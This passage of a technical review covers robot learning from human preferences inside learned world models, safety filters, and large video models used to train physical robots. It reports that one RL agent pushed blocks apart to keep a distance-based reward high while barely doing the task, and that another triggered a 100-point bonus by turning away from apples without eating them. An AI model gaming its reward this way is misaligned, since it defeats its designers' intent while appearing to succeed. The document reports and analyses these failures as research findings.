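All the falls in ReQueST's training were contractors' mistakes during recording. Rahtz and colleagues say they didn't try very hard to prevent them, and that more careful steering could bring the number close to zero. The agent was about as safe when they removed the unsafe recordings, which supports this. Even so, a 20-fold reduction from 900 falls would leave 45, which is far too many for a physical robot near a drop.

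ReQueST was safer, but it collected a third fewer apples than the model-free agent. Some of that gap may exist because the model-free agent received the true reward, while ReQueST had to learn it. The true reward gave 1 point for an apple and subtracted 1 for a fall. When the researchers tried penalties of 5 and 10, the model-free agent failed to learn the task. They did not test an agent that imitates people, which could also have avoided most falls in training. They argue that the quality of the demonstrations limits imitation.

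### Moving blocks and a faulty bonus

A second version of the arena contains two red blocks, and the distance between them determines the model-free agent's reward. Touching a block counts as unsafe. The model-free agent learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and it barely performed the task. ReQueST gained nothing from moving the blocks because its reward came from the learned model. It was the only method that could do the task. It had more unsafe events here than at the cliff edge because the blocks were hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

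ReQueST's reward sketches gave high scores for being near an apple, so the best behaviour would have been to walk up to one and stay there. To make the agent eat the apples, Rahtz and colleagues added a 100-point bonus whenever the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. This drop was meant to show that an apple had disappeared, but the agent sometimes triggered the bonus without eating, by approaching an apple, turning sharply away and looking back to start again.

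The size of the bonus also matters for safety. Each step beside the edge scored −1, so 20 such steps would lower a plan's score by about 20 points, much less than it could gain from one apple. The planner would therefore choose a risky route to an apple over a safe route that reached none. This probably caused little trouble in the larger arenas, where the apples were far from the edge, but it shows how a hand-written bonus can outweigh a danger that people have marked correctly.

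With simpler feedback, in which contractors labelled moments as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few examples of success. Sketches were more useful because they also gave partial credit for approaching an apple.

### More data and hidden tests

Rahtz and colleagues trained the dynamics model on datasets of different sizes, up to 100,000 trajectories of random actions. Its prediction error fell smoothly as the dataset grew, following a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced the error by about the same proportion. But even when trained on the largest dataset, the model still produced some blurred scenes and apples that appeared and disappeared. The researchers suspect that the network design was the main limit by then.

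The reward model needed much less data. The agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches, roughly a third of those collected. More feedback would probably not have recovered the missing apple unless the clips were also clearer.

The count of unsafe events leaves out the runs used to choose the reward model's settings. The model's error on held-out sketches poorly predicted how well the agent would perform, so the researchers chose the settings by running agents in the test environment. They acknowledge that this would not be possible in the real world. A team that did it with a physical robot would expose the hardware and bystanders to every bad setting.

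In principle, engineers could run the finished agent inside the dynamics model and look for accidents before deployment. Rahtz and colleagues could not rely on this because their model did not stay coherent for a whole episode or match the environment closely enough. They could still steer through the model by hand, for example walking backwards off the edge, and watch how the predicted reward changed. This can reveal specific faults without showing that the agent is safe.

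Their planner was also too slow for a physical robot arm, which has to respond quickly when a person nearby moves. With 50 machines working in parallel, the planner took about 15 minutes to run an episode representing 15 seconds of movement.

### Asking which clips are unsafe

DROPJ uses comparisons instead of sketches and asks directly about safety. In the experiments of Kazantzidis and colleagues, the software shows pairs of 20-step clips from the user's drives inside the learned model. It asks whether each clip is safe, and asks which one the user prefers only if both are. The answers determine a training label, the probability that the reward model should give to the first clip:

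| Answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 |
| Both are safe and the first is better | 0.75 |
| Both are unsafe, or both are safe and equally good | 0.5 |
| Both are safe and the second is better | 0.25 |
| Only the second clip is safe | 0 |

The label is 1 when only one clip is safe and 0.75 for an ordinary preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the loss for a label of 0.75 is lowest when the better clip's predicted return exceeds the other's by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, so training stops widening the gap there. With a label of 1, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so training keeps widening it.

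Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained this way prioritise safe behaviour. Their proof shows that safety labels push the reward model harder than ordinary labels do when its predictions are uncertain. At a prediction of 50%, the push is 0.5 for a safety label and 0.25 for an ordinary one. This explains the tendency but doesn't guarantee that a planner will avoid unsafe states, because a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh the learned penalty.

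The labels also treat all unsafe clips as equally bad. If an arm presses slightly too hard in one clip and dangerously hard in another, the pair is labeled 0.5, which trains the reward model to score both clips equally. The difference matters a great deal when a robot has already made a mistake and must choose the less harmful of two bad options. A third question about which unsafe clip is worse could capture this difference.

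### What safety cost in the racing game

The main Car Racing results used feedback from one labeller, and a second person repeated the DROPJ comparisons. In the evaluation, driving onto a new patch of road earned 10 points and each step on the grass or kerb lost 1. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, the conference version of the study, give the following averages over ten test drives of 1,000 steps:

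| Feedback | Average return | Steps on grass or kerb, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences with ties, both weights 1 | 2,423 | 63 |
| Safety weight 1, ordinary weight 0.75 | 2,097 | 0 |

The safety answers removed almost all driving on the grass but lowered the return by 13%. The scoring rule implies that the car covered about 210 new patches of road instead of 249, because it slowed down for bends. Slowing down is worth that loss in a city centre but not in a race. A model-free method trained on the true reward reached a return of about 2,800, but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

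Kazantzidis and colleagues describe DROPJ's training as having no unsafe states, but they count only the learning inside the model. The recordings used to train that model included some deliberate driving onto the grass, which stood in for past failures or controlled tests. In the 3D arena study, the researchers counted the contractors' mistakes, so the training figures from the two studies are not comparable.

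The search for good weights is another case where testing can hide risk. The conference paper reports results for 16 combinations of the two weights, and some of the resulting policies spent more than three quarters of their time on the grass. Multiplying each average by ten drives of 1,000 steps gives about 48,000 unsafe steps in total, nearly as many as the model-free method needed for training. Someone using DROPJ can avoid this search by starting with weights of 1 and 0.75, but these might not suit another task.

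DROPJ reached its best result after 500 answers, which took the user about 66 minutes, averaging 7.9 seconds each. The user also spent five minutes driving in the world model. Training that model took around ten hours on one graphics card, but the user didn't need to be present. ReQueST took more than three minutes to generate one 50-step clip, so the user would have waited about four hours for the version with the lowest crash rate.

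Neither total includes the 600 recorded drives needed to train the world model. DROPJ assumes these already exist. If each lasted 30 seconds, like the drives inside the model, recording them would take another five hours.

### Several dangers at once

The harder version, Obstacle Car Racing, adds potholes that slow the car and other cars it can hit. Here the user names the most serious danger in a pair of clips before choosing between them. Kazantzidis and colleagues used 1,000 queries with potholes alone and 1,500 with both potholes and cars. Answering the 1,500 would take about 3 hours 45 minutes. The user also had to drive inside the world model for half an hour, and the model took 42 hours to train.

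Separate weights for each danger let the researchers change the car's priorities. With potholes alone, lowering the pothole weight from 1 to 0.95 meant the car almost never left the road but hit potholes more often. Lowering the grass weight instead had the opposite effect, and the car sometimes drove onto the grass to keep well away from a pothole.

Such small changes can matter because the label determines how far apart training pushes the two returns. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the difference between the returns grows, but with a label of 0.98 it is lowest at a difference of about 3.9, and with 0.95 at about 2.9. The weights therefore need testing as carefully as any other safety setting.

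The dangers also affected one another. When the researchers lowered the weight for collisions from 1 to 0.98, the car hit more cars, which pushed it into more potholes. With all four weights at 1, the return was slightly below 2,000 and the car still had accidents of every kind. Lowering the ordinary weight to 0.75, which had worked in the simpler game, reduced collisions but increased contact with grass and potholes. It also weakened a useful warning, because clips in which the car headed towards a distant obstacle counted as ordinary preferences.

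A physical robot could have similar problems. If a user gives more weight to avoiding the face than to limiting force on the arm, the robot could press harder on the arm when it moves suddenly away from the face. Testing each safety setting separately would miss this.

### When danger gives no warning

People can teach a robot about a danger before it happens only if the danger has visible warning signs, people recognise them, and the dynamics model predicts them correctly. The edge of the arena meets these conditions.

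Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous. Suppose the cup slips when the grip force falls below 4 newtons. A clip with a grip of 4.1 newtons looks the same as one with 3.9 until the cup starts to move, and by then it may be too late to save the cup.

The researchers suggest practising with plastic cups so that the model can learn how cups fall without breaking any. This helps only if the plastic cup behaves like the porcelain one. If it is lighter or rougher, it may stay in a grip that the porcelain one would slip from. The robot may also keep the cup safe because people preferred clips in which it held on to the cup. But Rahtz and colleagues point out that staying close to good behaviour isn't always enough, since the blocks in their arena lay on the way to the apples.

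People's ability to recognise danger depends on the quality of the video as well as the task. The instructions for the 3D arena told contractors to score a moment as 0 if the image was too blurred to understand, which could mark a hidden danger as neutral. DROPJ lets people skip unclear clips instead. But two labellers who answered the same 600 DROPJ queries both skipped 172 of them, for reasons including ambiguous behaviour and scenes the model had drawn wrongly. Skipping protects the reward model from bad labels but may leave it with no information about the skipped situations.

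When both labellers answered a safety question, they gave conflicting answers for 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of those without one. The policy trained on the second labeller's answers also stayed off the grass, although it drove close to the edge slightly more often. Grass is easy to recognise from above, so labellers would probably agree less often about contact force or an insecure grip.

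A few wrong answers about safety can do serious damage. In tests with artificial errors, DROPJ still worked well when 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips were wrong. It was much more sensitive to errors about pairs with an unsafe clip, with some resistance up to an error rate of 10% and failure beyond 15%. The software could ask the user to check any answer that conflicts with a confident prediction from an ensemble of reward models. Kazantzidis and colleagues found in preliminary tests that this caught obvious mistakes, but it needs an initial set of correct answers.

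The reward model must also recognise the danger later. In Car Racing, changing the colour of either the grass or the road had little effect, but changing both greatly reduced performance. The researchers think the reward model had probably associated green with danger and grey with safety, so it could no longer identify where to drive, although a person would still recognise the road.

### Predicting a danger that the data omit

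In the 3D arena, the dynamics model only had to predict agents approaching the edge, and even the safe recordings included examples of this. Predicting an accident unlike anything in the data is much harder.

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car but included no recordings of it entering one of two forbidden regions. In the model's predictions, a car driving into that region suddenly jumped to a safe place. A person watching the predicted clip could reject it as impossible, but a planner relying on the model would treat the route through the forbidden region as safe.

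The opposite error also occurs. The model in the 3D arena predicted red blocks in arbitrary places when the real ones were not visible at the start, so Rahtz and colleagues chose starting positions from which the blocks were visible. A robot in a home cannot choose what it sees first, so it would need to look around before planning or remember what it saw earlier.

Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including past failures or controlled unsafe examples in the recordings, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam. This seems sensible when the robot can test the danger at low speed. For a scratching arm, engineers could press a padded dummy with different forces and cover it with different fabrics. They should still withhold some kinds of contact from training and test whether the ensemble's uncertainty is high for them.

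More data of the same kind may not help. With 25 recorded drives instead of 600, DROPJ's performance fell only slightly, although its world model could barely reproduce bends. With ten drives, it could no longer plan properly. A rough model can therefore be enough for a simple task, but this is little evidence of how DROPJ would handle a rare danger that is missing from all 600 drives.

### Limits that don't depend on the learned models

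Before a physical robot runs any of these plans, engineers need safeguards that work when the models are wrong. A force limit belongs in the low-level controller, which reads a sensor and can stop the motion without waiting for the planner. The limit has to allow for the controller's delay, and it is more effective if speed is limited too. Suppose the tip moves at 10 cm a second and pressing another centimetre into the skin adds 5 newtons, so the force rises by 50 newtons a second. If the controller takes 0.05 seconds to respond, a stop triggered at 5 newtons won't begin to slow the arm until the force reaches 7.5. At 2 cm a second, the force would reach only 5.5.

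The user and a supervisor should each have a stop button that they can reach and operate. Engineers must also decide what the robot should do when stopped, which depends on the task. A robot holding a porcelain cup should keep its gripper closed, but an arm pressing into someone's skin should relax or move away, because freezing in place would prolong the pressure.

Within the planner, hard constraints are stronger than learned penalties. The software can discard every plan with a predicted force above the limit and rank only the rest, whereas a large gain in comfort or speed could outweigh a learned penalty for too much force. If no plan remains, the robot stops safely and signals for help. The constraint still depends on the predicted force, so it cannot replace the sensor limit.

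Supervised trials should start at low speed and with no person in reach, for example with a padded dummy instead. Even a long series without accidents gives limited reassurance. If each trial had a 5% chance of an unsafe event, 60 trials in a row would still go well about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 clean trials, and 16 clean trials, the number of test rollouts used in the MoP-RL maze, would rule out only rates above about 17%. Changing the reward, the dynamics model or the user's surroundings can make earlier trials less relevant.

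### Filters that override the planner

A learned safety filter can check commands before the robot executes them. Seo and colleagues build theirs from a world model and recordings with labels for visible failures. A classifier gives each latent state z a safety margin ℓ(z), positive for safe states and negative for failures. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then estimates how close the robot will come to failure even if it does its best to stay safe. Without discounting, this value is:

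V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

Here z′ is the predicted state after action a. Taking the minimum keeps the worst moment in V, whereas an ordinary return could offset it with good moments later. Suppose an arm must stay at least 5 cm from someone's face. It is 7 cm away and needs 3 cm to stop. The current margin is 2 cm, but even full braking will leave the arm 4 cm away, so V is −1. A check on the current distance would allow the movement, while the filter should have intervened earlier.

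When the robot proposes a command, the filter predicts the next state. If V at that state is above a small threshold, the robot executes the command. Otherwise, a fallback policy trained to keep V as high as possible takes over.

To deal with missing data, Seo and colleagues also treat a transition as a failure if an ensemble's uncertainty about it exceeds a limit. They set the limit by conformal prediction, which uses held-out recordings to control how often the filter rejects familiar transitions. With a target rejection rate of 5%, at least 95% of familiar transitions should pass. There is no guarantee about what share of unfamiliar dangers the filter will catch, because the recordings contain no examples of them. The guarantee for familiar transitions also requires the held-out recordings to come from the same distribution as the training data.

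This filter worked on a physical Franka arm, including when a person steered the arm in a game of Jenga. Seo and colleagues report that the filter detected risky situations early and proposed safe alternatives. In another hardware test, *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trained a filter on hand-labelled images to prevent sweets from spilling out of a bag. The same filter protected a human operator and two learned policies, one strong and one weak. It took over when the operator tried to pull the closed end of the bag up sharply.

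Different users may forbid different things, which a fixed filter cannot accommodate. *AnySafe* (2025) lets someone specify an unsafe state with an image while the robot is in use. The filter measures how similar latent states are to that image and uses a calibrated threshold to decide which to avoid. For the scratching arm, the image might show the tip over a bandage. However, an image can't specify a painful force that isn't visible to the camera.

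### Combining a filter with learned preferences

Because these filters can override any policy, they could in principle protect a planner that uses a preference-trained reward, but the evidence for the filters and for such planners comes from separate work. The filters ran on real robots but learned about failures from labels or images, not pairwise preferences. ReQueST and DROPJ learned from real people but were tested in a 3D arena and racing games. Kazantzidis et al. and Rahtz et al. both leave physical robots to future work.

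The filter and the planner could fail together in ways that separate tests would miss. If they share a world model, one error in it can make both wrong. A planner that searches hard for high reward may also find more of the filter's mistakes than a human operator would. Training the filter's uncertainty estimate on different recordings could help, but the sensor-based force limit should stay in place.

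The software should also apply the filter in the imagined clips that users compare. Otherwise, a user may approve a smooth movement that the fallback policy would interrupt on the real arm. Filtered clips would let users judge those interruptions, but their answers should never be able to switch the filter off.

In a useful first experiment, engineers would train one reward from comparisons in a learned model, then run the same planner on a padded dummy with and without the filter, keeping the low-level force limit active throughout. They would record how often each version reached that limit, how often the filter intervened and whether the arm still completed the task. They should separately count accidents during data collection and under each rejected setting, because a low count for the final policy could otherwise hide most of the risk.

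## Using large video models with real robots

Most of the methods described so far fit a small dynamics model to one task, and few have run on a physical robot. In 2025 and 2026, several groups began training real robots inside much larger models. These are action-conditioned video models, scaled up from the video predictors described earlier. Developers train them first on large public collections of robot recordings, then on a smaller set from the target task.

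The policies they train this way are vision-language-action (VLA) models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the drawer", and output a short batch of commands called an action chunk. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *WMPO* that these policies need a world model that generates full images. A VLA model was trained on real images, so it can't directly use the compressed latent states that many earlier world models predict.

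### One round of training

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, describe a complete cycle on a Franka arm, whose tasks include drawing a closed circle on a whiteboard. They start with a VLA policy that has learned from 25 demonstrations of each type of task. The robot attempts each type 50 times with this policy, and the researchers record whether each attempt succeeded. They then fine-tune a pre-trained video model on these attempts, mixed with its original training data. From there a round goes as follows:

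1. The software takes a starting image from a real recording.
2. The policy chooses a chunk of commands, the video model generates the resulting images, and the policy chooses its next chunk from those images. This continues until there is a complete imagined attempt. The software generates 500 of them for each type of task.
3. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures and video, receives 16 frames from each attempt and judges whether the robot completed the instruction. The software counts the attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8.
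4. The policy trains to imitate the successful attempts, both real and imagined.
5. The robot tries the tasks again with the updated policy.
6. The researchers add these new attempts to the recordings and fine-tune the video model again.

The imagined attempts let the policy practise from situations in which it failed. In one recording, the robot didn't complete the circle. Starting from the first image of that recording, the software generated varied attempts and found some in which the robot succeeded.

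WMPO handles step 4 differently, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates eight attempts from the same image and compares them. Each attempt scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the commands in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts have the same result, the algorithm discards the group because there is nothing to compare. The policy must therefore succeed some of the time before this training can begin.

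Step 6 corrects a video model's tendency to show success too often, which comes from training on demonstrations that mostly succeed. Guo and colleagues replayed the real commands from 50 clips involving contact in their model; 20 of the clips had ended in failure on the robot. When fine-tuned only on demonstrations, the model wrongly showed success for 11 of the 20 failures. When also fine-tuned on the policy's own attempts, it did so for only one, but it wrongly showed failure for four of the 30 real successes, up from two.

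### Results on four robots

The table gives average success rates on physical robots. The robots, tasks and starting policies differ between rows, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Method | Robot and tasks | Real data for training | Success without the video model | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMPO | Mobile ALOHA, one insertion task | 200 demonstrations, 128 attempts | 53% from imitation, 60% with DPO | 70% |
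| World-Gymnast | WidowX arm, four tasks with drawers and a toy kitchen | An existing public dataset | 28.5% from imitation, 45% with a simulator | 67.5% |
| VLAW | Franka arm, five types of task | 25 demonstrations and 100 attempts per type | 46% at the start, 75.2% after imitating real successes | 86.8% |
| RISE | Two-armed AgileX robot, three tasks | 2,286 to 3,063 demonstrations and 507 to 610 attempts per task | 33% from imitation, 50% with RECAP | 88% |

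The WMPO task was to fit a square piece onto a stick with 5 mm of clearance. The comparison method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trained the policy on pairs of one successful and one failed attempt. Each method had 30 test attempts, so the gap between 60% and 70% is only three attempts. The evidence from simulation is stronger because it covers four tasks with 128 test attempts each. When both methods trained on the same 128 attempts, WMPO averaged 47.1% and DPO 37.3%. With 1,280 training attempts, they averaged 57.6% and 42.4%. The WMPO policy also learned to lift the piece and realign it after a collision, a behaviour that was not in the demonstrations.

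*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun et al., 2026) reports the comparison most relevant to replacing a simulator. The team trained the same starting policy separately in a video model and in SIMPLER, a hand-built simulator for this type of robot, then tested each trained policy about 50 times per task.

| Task | Imitation | Simulator | Video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
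| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The headline 18-fold improvement over imitation comes from the blue sink task, where the starting policy succeeded only 4% of the time. The improvement over simulator training is more informative, especially since the simulator training included digital copies of the test scenes and the video-model training did not include the test tasks. But some of that gap may come from different rewards instead of different dynamics. The starting policy almost always failed in the simulator, so Sharma and colleagues gave partial credit there, while they gave credit only for finishing in the video model.

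They also tried imitating only the successful imagined attempts, as VLAW does, but this barely helped, averaging 29% on the four tasks. They suggest that imitation is more vulnerable to false successes in the generated video. VLAW's better result fits this explanation, since its model had first learned from the policy's real failures.

Most of VLAW's improvement came from real practice. The detailed results show a total gain of 40.8 percentage points, although the abstract gives 39.2. Imitating the successful real attempts alone raised the success rate by 29.2 points, and the imagined attempts added the other 11.6. The imagined attempts also reduced the robot time needed. Halfway through, with 50 real attempts per type of task, VLAW reached 74.4%, while the policy without the video model needed 100 to reach 75.2%. That is a reduction of about 250 real attempts across the five types.

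In *RISE*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose harder tasks: sorting bricks from a moving conveyor, packing and zipping a backpack, and closing a box. Their method succeeded in 85%, 85% and 95% of 20 test attempts. RECAP, which learns from the same kind of recordings without generating new ones, succeeded in 50%, 40% and 60%. The abstract reports a 45-point gain on the backpack task, measured against RECAP. A policy trained with human corrections reached 50% on that task, so the gain over the best alternative was 35 points. The brick-sorting figure is also uncertain, because the complete method scores 85% in the main results but 70% in the tests of its components.

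Those component tests do help explain the improvement. Training only on recorded data gave 35% on brick sorting. Letting the policy propose new commands from recorded images gave 40%, and letting it continue from generated images gave 70%. Most of the benefit came from practising in situations the video model generated, which is the strongest evidence here that the learned dynamics contributed.

### What the rewards measured

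None of the four methods learned its reward from a person's choices between pairs of behaviours.

| Method | Source of the reward | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| WMPO | A classifier trained on real successes and failures | Whether the attempt succeeded |
| World-Gymnast | GPT-4o, a general vision-language model | Whether the robot completed the instruction |
| VLAW | A vision-language model fine-tuned on recorded successes and failures | Whether the robot completed the instruction |
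| RISE | A network trained on demonstrations and failed attempts | How far the task has progressed |

WMPO trained its classifier on short clips, labeling the last clip of each successful attempt a success and all other clips failures. The DPO comparison also took its pairs from these outcomes, not from people saying which of two successful insertions they preferred.

General vision-language models are less reliable for judging whether an attempt succeeded. Guo and colleagues tested theirs on 40 attempts. With yes-or-no answers, it labeled eight of the 18 failures as successes. Requiring a success probability above 0.8 greatly reduced these errors, at the risk of discarding some successful attempts.

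The RISE network learns to predict how much of a demonstration has elapsed at each frame. A frame one quarter of the way through gets a target of 0.25, and the last frame gets 1. These targets alone would miss many mistakes, so Yang and colleagues added temporal-difference learning, which passes the final result of an attempt back to earlier frames, with +1 for success and −1 for failure. To score a chunk of commands, the software averages the predicted progress over the generated frames and subtracts the progress at the start. Suppose the robot holds a blue brick and the predicted progress is 0.40. If the generated frames average 0.46 when it moves towards the blue bin and 0.33 when it moves towards the yellow bin, the two chunks score +0.06 and −0.07. RISE can therefore score a few seconds of movement without generating video of the whole task.

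These rewards all describe what almost anyone would call success. Two people watching a robot scoop peanuts would probably agree on whether the peanuts reached the bowl, but they might disagree about whether the robot moved too fast or came too close to a glass. A success score is the same for a gentle scratch and a painful one if both reach the itch, and a progress score reflects the pace of whoever gave the demonstrations. The four studies therefore support using learned dynamics on real robots, but they don't show that a robot can learn one user's preferences this way.

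Step 3 of the same loop could use a reward model trained on a user's comparisons. The loop would also supply suitable pairs, because GRPO already generates eight attempts from one starting image. But the user would have to distinguish between attempts that all succeed, and the video would have to show the differences clearly enough to judge.

### Where people's judgements enter

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, use comparisons to train a general reward model for many robots. Their dataset has more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. The comparisons require no new human answers because the software constructs them in three ways:

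- It ranks a successful demonstration above a failed attempt at the same instruction, or an attempt with more recorded progress above one with less.
- It ranks a video that matches the instruction above a video of a different task.
- It plays part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work, and ranks the original higher.

ROBOMETER also learns to predict progress and success for each frame. Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward model, it has a separate output for comparisons, and its per-frame rewards come from the progress output. The comparisons still help train the progress output because both outputs share one network. Failed attempts can therefore contribute to training even when their exact progress is unknown. Every video has eight frames, so the network can't use length as a clue to quality.

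Liang and colleagues report that ROBOMETER was 32% better than earlier models at telling successful attempts from poor ones, and that policies using it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative in each application. But it is trained on comparisons of which video better fits an instruction, not which one a particular user prefers, so in preference learning it is most naturally used as a prior.

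*CLIFT* collects comparisons from real people. Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFT*, taught a Unitree G1 humanoid to pack a box, insert a bottle into a carrier and pass a plate from one hand to the other. Their policy was Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA model whose owner lets outsiders submit training data but not see or change the network directly. The reward model comes from 100 human comparisons:

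1. People watch pairs of real attempts and choose the one that better satisfies the task.
2. A vision-language model proposes several sets of step-by-step scores for each attempt.
3. The software adds up each set and keeps those that best match the people's rankings. If a person preferred attempt B, scores that total 8 for A and 11 for B would match, while scores of 12 and 9 would not.
4. A reward model trains on the selected scores and can then score new attempts without asking anyone.

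The software compares each chunk of a new attempt with other chunks that began from similar-looking images. It marks the top 30% as positive and the rest as negative. The policy trains on both, with the mark as part of its input, and always receives the positive mark when it runs on the robot. Clumsy chunks can therefore be marked negative even if the attempt succeeded.

Chen and colleagues report success rates close to 100% with two hours of demonstrations and two rounds of 100 real attempts for each task. This is evidence that a modest number of human comparisons can guide a large policy on a physical robot. However, CLIFT has no dynamics model, so the robot had to perform every attempt. Choosing between proposed scores is also more limited than learning them from scratch. For example, if the vision-language model never proposes scores that penalise hard pressing, comparisons cannot select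 them. The reward model also stays fixed after the first answers, as in DROPJ.

The question in CLIFT was still which attempt did the task better. To learn one person's preferences, a robot would need that person's answers, kept separate from everyone else's. Averaging answers from a user who likes light pressure and one who likes firm pressure could produce a reward that suits neither.

People can also judge or steer the video model itself. *ReWorld* uses preferences about the generated video, which can improve the model that a robot practises in. As with RENEW's realism queries, a person may find one video more believable without preferring what the robot does in it. In *Hi-WM* (2026), people intervene inside the learned model. An intervention shows what a person would do at that moment, so it is closer to a demonstration than a comparison. This could help teach a robot to recover from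 mistakes without making them on the hardware, but it needs a user who can steer, as DROPJ does.

### When imagined rewards mislead

In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewards based on generated video mislead a system choosing training examples. They also trained a second model to catch the worst cases.

The experiments used 40 simulated manipulation tasks. Each starting situation had five candidate sequences of up to eight commands, or 0.4 seconds of movement. One, called the source, was an existing training example, and the other four came from the policy. The simulator carried out all five and a video model generated a video of each, so that a score based on the generated video could be compared with what happened in the simulator.

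The true quality of each candidate came from the simulator's measurements of progress (P), correctness of the goal (G), quality of manipulation (M), stability (E) and safety (S), each between 0 and 1:

(0.35P + 0.30G + 0.20M + 0.15E) × (0.35 + 0.65S)

Suppose a movement scores 0.9 for progress and goal and 0.8 for manipulation and stability. Its quality is 0.865 with a perfect safety score and 0.30 with a safety score of zero. The formula also caps the quality of movements that are unsafe or achieve little. Kong and colleagues chose these weights themselves, so the formula is another hand-written reward.

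A reward model learned to predict this quality from the generated video, the instruction and the commands, but not very accurately. In 384 test situations, it ranked two candidates correctly 57.8% of the time and found the best of the five 33.1% of the time. The same kind of model found the best candidate 30.0% of the time with only the first image, and 50.5% with a recording of the real movement. The generated video therefore provided only about 15% of the benefit of a real recording. The test is hard because candidates lasting less than half a second are often nearly identical, but a planner has to make many such close choices.

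Choosing the candidate with the highest predicted score replaced the source in 310 of the 384 situations, and the new example was actually worse in 219 of those 310. Average quality still rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460, because the improvements were larger than the losses.

The remedy is a model called an auditor, which trains on cases where the real result is known and learns to flag large overestimates. An overestimate counts as large if the predicted quality is at least 0.58, the real quality is at most 0.42 and the gap between them is at least 0.20. The auditor's inputs include the predicted scores, their uncertainty and simple measures of video quality. The software replaces the source only if the new candidate's predicted score is more than 0.15 higher and the auditor's risk score is at most 0.50.

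| Selection rule | Examples replaced | Better than the source | Worse than the source | Success of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every source | 0 | – | – | 73.25% |
| Highest predicted score | 310 | 91 | 219 | 74.23% |
| Score at least 0.15 higher | 186 | 65 | 121 | 74.78% |
| Score margin and auditor | 111 | 52 | 59 | 76.25% |

The replacement counts come from the test situations, and the success rates come from policies trained on a separate set of 800 examples. The auditor added 1.47 percentage points to the success rate. When the other rules made the same number of replacements, the best of them reached 75.65%, 0.6 points below the auditor. Success rates varied by about that much between training runs, although the auditor did better in all three. Even with the auditor, more than half of the replacements were worse than the source.

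A further test used a physical JAKA arm that pushed blocks and moved cups. The share of selected attempts that completed the task without a collision or other fault rose from 58% to 70%. In one case the auditor rejected a push that reached the goal but hit an obstacle. However, the auditor scored recordings of real movements, so the test shows that it can recognise careless execution, but not that it can detect errors in generated video on a real robot.

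The method also doesn't currently save any robot time. The policy trains on real executions of the selected commands, so a robot or simulator has to carry out every candidate first. The reward model and auditor used a dataset of 32,000 pairs of real and generated movements. A simulator can produce these easily, but if a physical arm needed ten seconds for each movement and reset, collecting them would take about 89 hours. A preference-learning project could apply the idea on a smaller scale by having the robot carry out the movements in a sample of the clips that users liked, then checking which features of the predictions go with disappointing results. It could then withhold clips with those features from users until the model improves.

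### Choosing between a small model and a large one

A small model trained for one task and a large pre-trained model have different requirements. No study described here compares the two on the same recordings, so the choice between them has to be based on separate results.

| | Small model for one task | Large pre-trained video model |
|---|---|---|
| Task data | 1,000 to 2,500 simulated trajectories for MoP-RL, about 600 real episodes for the two-armed robot described earlier | From 25 demonstrations and 100 attempts in VLAW to more than 3,600 recordings for brick sorting in RISE |
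| Computing | One to two hours on a consumer graphics card for a MoP-RL run | About 32 GPU-days per task to fit the RISE models, after 112 GPU-days of pre-training |
| Time to generate behaviour | Short enough to search many plans | Up to two seconds for 1.7 seconds of video in RISE |
| Contact | Can predict force if the robot measures it | Shows visible results of contact, but not force |

Pre-training can reduce the data each task needs, but each task still needs some. Before fine-tuning, VLAW's model was too inaccurate for tasks that involve contact. RISE needed thousands of recordings per task even with pre-training. On brick sorting, RISE's success rate was 15% without pre-training and 70% with it. This is good evidence that a large model benefits from earlier recordings, but it doesn't show how a small model would have done.

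A team needs less computing if it can start from someone else's pre-trained model. World-Gymnast started from one, and its policy training took one to two days on four large graphics processors. WMPO used 32 processors to train its video model and policy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method moves the bottleneck from physical interaction to computing.

A video model's speed affects what kind of preference learning is possible. MoP-RL tests 1,000 sequences before each command. At two seconds per sequence, one copy of the RISE video model would take about 33 minutes to choose one command. This is a good reason to use large models to train a policy in advance, as all four methods do, rather than to plan while the robot waits.

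Asking a user to compare two random clips is more practical, since a pair would take about four seconds to generate, roughly as long as a person takes to answer. Choosing the most informative pair from 50 clips would first take 100 seconds of computing, so the software should prepare queries in batches before the session. Yang and colleagues report that another large model, Cosmos, was much slower, taking more than ten minutes to generate a clip of the same length.

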